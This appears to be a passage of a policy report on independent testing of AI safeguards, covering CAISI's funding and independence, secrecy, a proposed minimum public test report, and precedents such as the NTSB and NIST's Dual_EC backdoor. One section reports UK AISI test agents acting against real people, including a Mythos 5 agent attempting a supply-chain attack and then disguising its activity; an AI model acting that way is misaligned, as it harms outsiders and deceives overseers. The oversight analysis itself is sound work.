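CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. A third of that is temporary because it comes from a $10 million government loan that CAISI will spend over two years. UK AISI has a little under $90 million, almost six times as much. Even with its larger staff, it can spend up to twice as much per employee, which helps when a test needs a lot of computing power or outside specialists. The $20 million a year for CAISI in the House bill would still be less than a quarter of UK AISI's funding.

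Both budgets look small beside the companies' own. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that search would cost $1.75 million, more than a tenth of CAISI's budget for the year.

A poorly funded evaluator also depends more on the companies it tests. Anthropic promised in June to lend its government partners technical staff and computing power. The offer would help CAISI run larger tests, but a team that borrows computing power from a developer has less freedom to choose what to test and for how long.

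### UK AISI's agents attack real people

Even an evaluator with money and access can't safely run every test it would like to. In a July 2026 cyber evaluation, UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and other models live internet access. While working on two challenges, some agents acted against real people and organisations. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

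The activity had begun three days earlier. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). Agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. Mythos 5 was responsible for all but two of the 19 incidents, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. (This does not establish that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour, which would also depend on how many runs each model had.)

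In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that when challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The project's maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

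Missing instructions seem to explain part of what happened. But in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still misbehaved, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. UK AISI believes active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour and plans to use it in future tests. By 1 October it had changed the security of its evaluations, though some work remained. AISI's list of posts shows that it published an analysis of Mythos 5's attack on 23 October.

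The incident took place in a capability evaluation, but the risk it exposed also limits safeguard evaluations. To learn whether a jailbreak unlocks a whole attack, testers have to let the jailbroken agent attempt one. On the live internet, the agent may attack strangers. On a sealed network, it can't look things up or download tools as a real attacker's agent would, so it may do worse than it would outside. Testers can build a more realistic copy of the internet, but this takes money and time, and a developer may want the results within 30 days.

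UK AISI published its account about a week after it discovered the problem. It disclosed the number of runs, the models involved and its failure to notice the problem sooner. CAISI has not been able to publish that much about any of its tests of American safeguards in 2026.

### The case for secrecy

Testers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers, and published test requests can end up in a model's training data. A government evaluator may also know which laboratory step a particular terrorist group got wrong and be unable to reveal it.

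Confidentiality also makes companies more open with testers. In 2025 Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI lists of known weaknesses and internal reports on its safeguards, which would have been reckless if the testers could publish whatever they liked. This is a serious argument for confidentiality in the United States and Britain, where a company can stop cooperating if it dislikes what an evaluator publishes.

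None of this is a reason to withhold how long the testers worked, which version they had or whether they succeeded. UK AISI's paragraphs about Fable 5 cover most of this without describing a technique. Publishing these details has not stopped the companies from cooperating. OpenAI invited UK AISI to attack GPT-5.6 after publishing UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and when Anthropic withheld a model, it appears to have been following the US government's wishes. However, the developers published those findings themselves and could choose the wording, so they might be less tolerant of a CAISI report they could not edit.

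GAO's study is some evidence on that point. All four companies gave interviews and sent comments, even though GAO wrote and published the report itself. But they had an interest in answering Congress's auditor, and they might be less forthcoming with a body that asks for unprotected models.

A second group with security clearances could check results that must stay classified. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and resources. The second check would catch some mistakes, but the public would still have to take the conclusion on trust.

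### A minimum public report

A useful public report on a safeguard test could fit on half a page. The entries below describe an invented test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Launch configuration 4.2, tested 3–21 March; the public has had the same configuration since 2 April |
| Access | The guarded product and an unprotected model; no live classifier scores; no account bans |
| Effort | Four specialists, 310 hours in total |
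| Scope | Cyber misuse, 60 tasks, 20 of them held back; biology not tested |
| Outcome | One universal jailbreak after 85 hours; it worked on 14 of the 20 held-back tasks |
| Unresolved findings | The testers have not checked the developer's repair; one narrow jailbreak still works |
| Approval | The test team wrote the text; the developer removed two technical details; no official changed the conclusions |

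A customer could learn from this that a skilled team can break the product's safeguards with about two working weeks of one person's time, and that no independent party has confirmed the fix. The entry on biology would keep a salesperson from claiming that the test covers every danger.

The last entry, a line on approval of the wording, is the easiest to forget. When Anthropic reported CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, readers could not tell whether CAISI had approved the wording. With this entry, they would know that, and also whether a political appointee had edited the text. If the testers had classified findings, the existence of a classified annex could be listed here without describing its contents.

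Attackers would also learn something from the report, mainly that a universal jailbreak exists and takes about 85 hours to find, which might encourage a few people to try. In ordinary software security, researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That would be too long here, because models change quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after 69, so the report would come out after customers had moved to a different product. A better compromise would be to publish six of the items at launch and state that an unrepaired weakness exists, but withhold its description for a few weeks.

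UK AISI's account of Fable 5 shows that the format is practical, since it already gives the version, the approximate effort, the scope, the outcome and what the team had not finished. It lacks only a full description of the testers' access and the name of whoever approved the text. CAISI could write all seven items into its agreements with developers, and developers could include them in their system cards without waiting for CAISI.

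The format would not prevent a weak test. A developer could offer generous access for only four days, or an evaluator could choose easy tasks. But readers would at least see that testing lasted only four days, and they could ask why the company had not allowed more.

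## Can a government impartially test a system it has restricted?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export control on Claude Fable 5 in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). CAISI has no power to restrict any model. BIS, which administers export controls, has separate staff and managers, but both bodies report to Lutnick. CAISI does so through the director of NIST, and BIS through Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. Lutnick also lifted the restriction, saying that Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*.

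CAISI's researchers were therefore assessing safeguards on which the head of their department had taken a position, or was about to. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that anyone was influenced by it. The conflict matters most to people who have seen only the verdict. If CAISI had published its attack budget and results, readers could have judged the safeguards for themselves and worried less about who employs the testers.

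### Four kinds of independence

A tester can be independent of the developer, the regulator, political leaders, and its own earlier work. CAISI is independent of each to a different degree.

Developers do not pay CAISI for tests, but they can refuse it access, and Anthropic has promised to lend it staff and computing power. People also move between CAISI and the companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was CAISI's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer. By the end of November he was on OpenAI's board, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). Few people have the skills for this work, so some movement is unavoidable, and it does not show that CAISI went easy on anyone. Still, a waiting period before staff join a company they have tested would make CAISI's verdicts easier to trust.

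A tester is independent of the regulator if nobody who can punish the developer can also influence the test result. CAISI is only partly independent in this sense, because Lutnick oversees both CAISI and BIS. It is even less independent of political leaders, who can replace its director, have halted its reports on models, and were planning in October to move three of its senior officials to the White House. CAISI may also be judging its own earlier work, depending on how much it helped Anthropic repair Fable 5.

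Other testers have different limitations. UK AISI had no stake in the American export control, but it needs developers' consent to test their systems. GAO works for Congress and tested the chatbots without asking the companies, but it does not have CAISI's access to unprotected models. A private testing firm does not answer to Lutnick, but it may depend on the developer for its income.

A tester with none of these ties may still fail to win the government's trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. A rule against taking developers' money would not address this criticism, because it concerns the evaluators' beliefs and friends.

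### Pressure in both directions

While the restriction was in force, a harsh verdict from CAISI would have supported Lutnick's decision to impose it. Once he wanted to end the dispute, a favourable verdict would have helped him explain why the model could return. These incentives could have influenced the testing without anyone giving an order, because researchers who know what their superiors hope to hear may spend longer looking for a jailbreak, or stop sooner, without noticing.

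The direction of the pressure on the tester affects how much a reader can learn from a favourable verdict. The invented figures below show how far such a verdict should change a reader's mind, assuming that strong and weak safeguards were equally likely before the test.

| The tester's situation | Chance of praising strong safeguards | Chance of praising weak safeguards | Chance that praised safeguards are strong |
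|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Pressure to justify the restriction | 50% | 2% | 96% |
| Pressure to justify lifting it | 95% | 60% | 61% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two. Praise is the strongest evidence in the table when the tester's superiors wanted criticism, but it raises the reader's confidence only slightly above the initial even odds when the superiors wanted a settlement.

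CAISI's defenders can point out that its researchers praised the old safeguards as well as the new ones. Praising the old ones went against the department's own action, since it implied that Lutnick had taken a well-protected product off the market. On this view, the verdict belongs in the second row.

The counter-argument is about timing. Anthropic reported the verdict on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, after more than two weeks of talks. By then both sides wanted the dispute to end. Praise for both sets of safeguards let Anthropic say that its product had been safe all along, and let officials say that the company had made it safer still. If CAISI formed its opinion during those talks, the third row of the table fits the case better.

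Transformer reports that CAISI "seems to have tested the model itself" days before the model went offline. If that test covered the safeguards and the researchers already thought highly of them, they formed that opinion before the dispute began. But the test may have covered only the model's capabilities, and the researchers may not have expressed an opinion until later.

The department also seems to have left Anthropic to publicise the verdict. If officials had wanted a favourable report to justify their change of course, they would probably have published it themselves. But they may have kept quiet because praise for the old safeguards made the original order look worse.

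### Testing one's own repair

Anthropic says it trained the new classifier while "working closely with the government", and that CAISI then tested it. If the same researchers advised on the design and ran the tests, they were reviewing their own work. They would have tended to look for attacks they had already thought of, and they would have been partly responsible for any failure they found.

Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from designing financial information systems for the public companies they audit, to keep the audits impartial. A firm may report a weakness in such a system, but it may not build the replacement and then certify it.

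Anthropic does not say which part of the government it worked with on the classifier. CAISI may have contributed only test results, in which case it reviewed only Anthropic's work. Red-teamers ordinarily tell developers how an attack succeeded, and a team that knows the old attack is well placed to check that it no longer works. Impartial testing becomes harder when testers recommend a particular design. CAISI could keep two small teams, one to advise on repairs and one to attack them, or ask UK AISI to attack them.

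Neither arrangement would address the problem of the department reviewing its own decisions. Lutnick's department decided that Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave unrestricted and later decided that Anthropic had dealt with the danger. No outside body confirmed either decision.

### How to tell bias from sound judgement

A biased tester and an honest one could both have called Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, so the wording of the verdict is little evidence of impartiality. Records of the test would be more useful. If CAISI had defined "strong" in writing before testing and kept to that definition, it would have had less room to adjust its conclusion to suit the politics. Dated drafts would show whether the assessment changed after officials outside the test team read it.

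CAISI could also compare the old and new safeguards without telling its graders which was which. Anthropic would supply the two configurations as A and B, and someone outside the grading team would hold the key. The graders would then judge answers without being told which version the department wanted to approve, though an experienced tester might recognise the new classifier because it blocks more ordinary coding.

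The best evidence on impartiality would be a second team's result on the same configuration with a similar attack budget. UK AISI's work on the launch safeguards comes closest. It quickly found a jailbreak, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's praise. The disagreement could come from bias, different access, or different definitions of a strong safeguard.

Over several years, researchers could check whether CAISI's verdicts follow the department's interests by comparing verdicts on companies in and out of favour, and verdicts from before and after a restriction, where the measured effort to break the safeguards was about the same. There are far too few cases to do that now. According to Transformer, the administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which would be a second case if CAISI's findings on it were public.

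### How much did CAISI's opinion count?

Transformer describes CAISI as "only peripherally involved" in the decisions on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It attributes the June order to a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently mattered less, although he signed the letter. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

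Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles had not usually taken part in day-to-day AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

CAISI's weakness makes one kind of bias less likely, because officials who paid little attention to its findings had little reason to demand particular ones. That weakness also means CAISI's favourable opinion may have had nothing to do with the end of the restriction, even though Anthropic announced the two together. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and people who lose an argument inside government often talk to journalists. Still, nothing public suggests that a CAISI finding decided either the order or its removal.

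A senior administration official gave a different explanation for the order, telling Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the export controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Several sources said officials had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

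The two sides also disagreed about how much the workaround exposed. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique it had reviewed exposed a few minor flaws that weaker models could also find. CAISI was well placed to check, probably within days, by running the technique on harder targets and comparing the results with those of the unguarded model. If CAISI ran such a test, neither side cited the result.

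### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, a move people attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic.

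The Commerce Department's account is milder. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Her sources said Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall. A spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership" but did not explain what Burns lacked.

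There was a reasonable case against Burns as director. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and he had recently worked at Anthropic, so people would have questioned any favourable result. Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, as officials with a conflict of interest often do. He had also worked at OpenAI, which CAISI tests too, but that does not seem to have been the objection.

His removal may have made CAISI look more independent of one developer, but it also showed the staff how easily the White House could replace their director. Fall resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took on the additional role of acting CAISI director, according to a Commerce spokesperson cited in The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026). An acting head with another full-time job is poorly placed to defend an unwelcome finding, whatever his own views.

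### The case for giving one body both jobs

Separating testers from regulators has drawbacks. A regulator can demand the launch configuration, the model without its safeguards, and enough time to test, while a tester that relies on voluntary cooperation has to accept what the developer offers. UK AISI, for example, had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

A regulator with its own specialists can also check the claims it receives. In June the government acted on a report that came through Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Bessent. Rasser argues that private, unvalidated corporate claims then dictated a public outcome, which he calls "the very definition of capture". Amazon invests in Anthropic and builds its own models, so officials had reason both to take its report seriously and to want a second opinion.

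Test findings also need to have consequences. UK AISI could not confirm OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI put the model on sale anyway. A body that both tested and regulated could have required OpenAI to provide a working copy before the launch.

Developers may become less candid with a government that can restrict their products. Anthropic shared known weaknesses in 2025, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to allow this if the recipients could use the information to ban the product. It is unclear from the events of June how large this effect is. Anthropic responded to the restriction by promising more access, so the threat of regulation can also produce cooperation. But it made that promise while it needed the government's permission to sell its best model, and a company under less pressure might respond by putting less in writing.

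Rasser proposes a review agency created by statute, with emergency powers designed for AI and safeguards against capture. He also wants allied governments to recognise each other's assessments. The agency would still both test AI systems and hold power over them, and political leaders might still try to direct it. He responds that the existing system already has those faults and that they are harder to see there. That argument is persuasive about June 2026, but a permanent agency with a badly designed appointment process could repeat the same mistakes with more authority.

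### The European Commission as tester and regulator

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able both to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, through its AI Office, and to restrict that model or fine its provider. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, which also promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. The Commission's members are politicians who also negotiate with the United States on trade.

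European law limits the resulting conflicts in several ways. The Commission can use independent evaluators, and a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI providers can alert it to dangerous models. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. A fined provider can take the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Anthropic had less protection in June. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and the controls took effect immediately. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority, but officials lifted the controls a week later.

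The Commission's first four months are too short to show whether its evaluators reach unwelcome conclusions or whether its leaders accept them. The most informative case would be the AI Office finding a model's safeguards adequate after a commissioner had publicly called the model dangerous, or the reverse. A penalty upheld in court would also be good evidence, because the judges would have examined technical findings they had not ordered.

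### Air accidents

The closest American precedent for separating CAISI from Commerce is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. The board often had to say that the FAA's rules or inspections had contributed to a crash. Congress removed the board from the department in a 1974 law, reasoning that no agency could do such work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the others.

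A body like CAISI should not have to criticise its own department to do its job. If CAISI had concluded that the Fable 5 restriction was unnecessary, it would have had to do so, as the board did before 1974. The board has no power to regulate airlines, but the secretary of transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. CAISI could have a similar right to an answer without gaining any power over developers.

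The National Transportation Safety Board's independence did not guarantee that anybody would act on its recommendations. In 1972, after a cargo door blew off a DC-10 in flight, the board recommended changes to the door. The FAA let the manufacturer handle the matter through voluntary notices to airlines, and in March 1974 the same fault brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. The board is also exposed to politics. President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

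The comparison fails because CAISI lacks the board's access to evidence. The board investigates after a crash, when there is wreckage to examine and everyone agrees that something went wrong, and it can compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence. CAISI tries to find weaknesses before anyone is hurt, and the developer may decline to supply the model. If Congress separated CAISI from Commerce without giving it a right of access, CAISI could become more independent but have less access to the models it tests.

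### Nuclear power

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s, critics said it was too close to the industry to regulate it firmly. At hearings in 1972, some of the commission's own specialists questioned whether its rules for emergency cooling systems were adequate. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development of nuclear power to a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department.

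Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation but left technical assessment with the regulator, giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office. This precedent therefore points to a different conflict at CAISI, between measuring the dangers of American models and helping American technology dominate abroad. Moving CAISI out of Commerce would not remove that conflict if its promotional duties moved with it.

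The old commission had much more power than CAISI. It licensed reactors, ran the government's nuclear weapons complex, and had spent heavily on the technology it was supposed to regulate. CAISI has no licensing power and builds no commercial models, so it has much less of its own work and spending to protect. Its promotional duties could still influence what it chooses to test and how it describes the results.

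### A random-number generator

NIST itself provides the third precedent. In 2006 it published a standard with four methods of producing the random numbers that encryption needs. The National Security Agency had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. This generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. It derives each output from *s* × Q and its next secret from *s* × P. If somebody chose the points so that P = *d* × Q and kept *d*, that person could calculate

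*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × P,

and so go from an output to the next secret, and from there to all later outputs.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST then advised against using it and later withdrew it. Outside advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own so it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

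The episode damaged trust in NIST, although nobody showed that its staff had known of a backdoor. They had relied on a partner with more expertise and a different purpose. CAISI now has a similar relationship with the NSA and the other security agencies that take part in its tests. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409. To keep its reputation, CAISI needs enough expertise to disagree with these agencies.

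Anyone could read the Dual_EC standard and do the mathematics, so researchers found the problem in 2007, a year after publication. Nobody outside the government and Anthropic can repeat CAISI's test of Fable 5 from one sentence in a company's announcement, so a mistake in that test could go undetected for longer. It would probably matter less, though, because developers replace their models every few months, while a cryptographic standard may stay in use for decades.

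### A law for CAISI

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law and has the best-documented text of the current proposals. The 16 June version keeps the centre inside NIST and has the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, appoint its director. It sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on dismissal, so the leadership changes of 2026 could happen again.

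The bill's strongest protection would bar any government body from using what a developer gives CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. Companies could then share their weaknesses with CAISI with less fear that BIS would use the information against them. But the rule could also stop BIS from acting on a serious danger that CAISI had learned about from the developer, while officials could still act on a tip from another company. It is unclear whether a jailbreak that CAISI finds in a borrowed model would count as information from the developer under the bill.

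The bill would also let the director publish evaluations at his or her discretion, which would make a pause like the one in June harder to justify. Developers' information would stay confidential unless they agreed to its release. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would address the problem Transformer describes, in which officials make decisions without CAISI, and would give CAISI no regulatory power.

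The bill names jailbreaks, which CAISI's current mandate does not mention, and would require the director to "evaluate and improve" security measures against them. This would settle whether testing safeguards is part of CAISI's job, but it would also write the self-review problem into law, because the centre would assess defences it had helped to build. The centre would also keep its duty to ensure American leadership in AI.

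The committee sent the bill to the full House in June, and it seems to have gone no further. Roll Call's account of the committee meeting suggests that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expected to revisit the funding before a floor vote. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were preparing a separate AI safety bill in September.

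Under the bill, the commerce secretary may study whether to make the centre a separate agency within the department or move it elsewhere in the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Each move would replace one conflict with another. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, so its testers would find it even harder to persuade people that they could judge Anthropic's models fairly. The same objection applies to Liu's proposal, published by the Federation of American Scientists, to use research centres under Defense Department contracts as outside assessors.

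### Licensed private verifiers

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a private verifier licensed by CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The verifier would check whether the developer follows its published safety framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It would need enough access to company materials to do this and would report to CAISI.

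If private organisations did the audits, the commerce secretary's staff would no longer have to judge each model. State attorneys general could also receive the audits, which would make it harder for a federal department to suppress one. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. They could probably also pay specialists more than the government does, which matters for testing safeguards by attacking them.

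The draft would create a conflict of interest for verifiers. A developer that can choose its verifier may prefer one with a reputation for leniency, as issuers of mortgage securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CAISI could revoke a licence for a serious failure of independence or for obsolete methods, but it would first have to notice the problem. Verifiers would also be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, which would remove one reason to be careful.

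Licensing could expose verifiers to political pressure again. CAISI's director would still be the secretary's appointee, and a verifier that contradicted the secretary on a prominent model might worry about keeping its licence. CAISI could also collect fees from verifiers and large developers, which would shift some of its financial dependence from Congress to the industry.

A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have GAO report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary that compares the two bills. This check is useful because GAO does not license auditors or answer to the commerce secretary, so it could criticise both. The administration has also considered an independent body with industry input, like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, according to Claims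 Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA's members pay for their own supervision, so that design would need a similar check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) supports outside audits because outsiders cannot reliably check the leading companies' claims about safety and security. An audit could improve that, but under the draft it might consist mostly of comparing a company's conduct with its own documents. The summary includes no requirement that a verifier spend a particular amount of time trying to jailbreak the product.

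Transformer reported in July that the draft's sponsors had not introduced it and that its restrictions on state AI laws left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors have been trying to pass parts of it separately, including the bill on CAISI.

### Examiners inside the companies

A third approach would put government staff in the developers' offices. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes stationing teams of federal examiners at companies that build the most advanced models, based on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would test whether each model's safeguards match its risk. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies would together define hazard levels and the protection each level requires.

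If government examiners worked inside AI companies, developers could no longer decide which prototype to show the government or how long testers may have it. Examiners would see safeguards while engineers were building them, so they could catch a change between the tested and released versions. But after years with the same colleagues in the same building, they might come to share the company's view of which risks matter, a criticism bank supervisors have faced for decades. Rotating examiners between companies would help, though they would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful.

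*The Frontier Scenario*, a work of fiction by the think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a similar scheme at an invented company. In it, 10 to 12 resident examiners study how the company behaves, while a separate team from a national laboratory spends 30 days testing each new model. The separation keeps the examiners' friendships and earlier advice from influencing the tests. But the laboratory team tests the model before the company adds its safeguards, to learn what the model can do, and does not attack the finished product. The dispute over the team's findings also never becomes public.

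The November framework is a short policy outline, not a bill. It names no sponsor and does not say which agency would employ the examiners. If they worked for the Commerce Department, they would answer to the same secretary who restricted Fable 5. A new independent agency would avoid that, but Congress would have to create it, fund it and decide when a president may dismiss its head.
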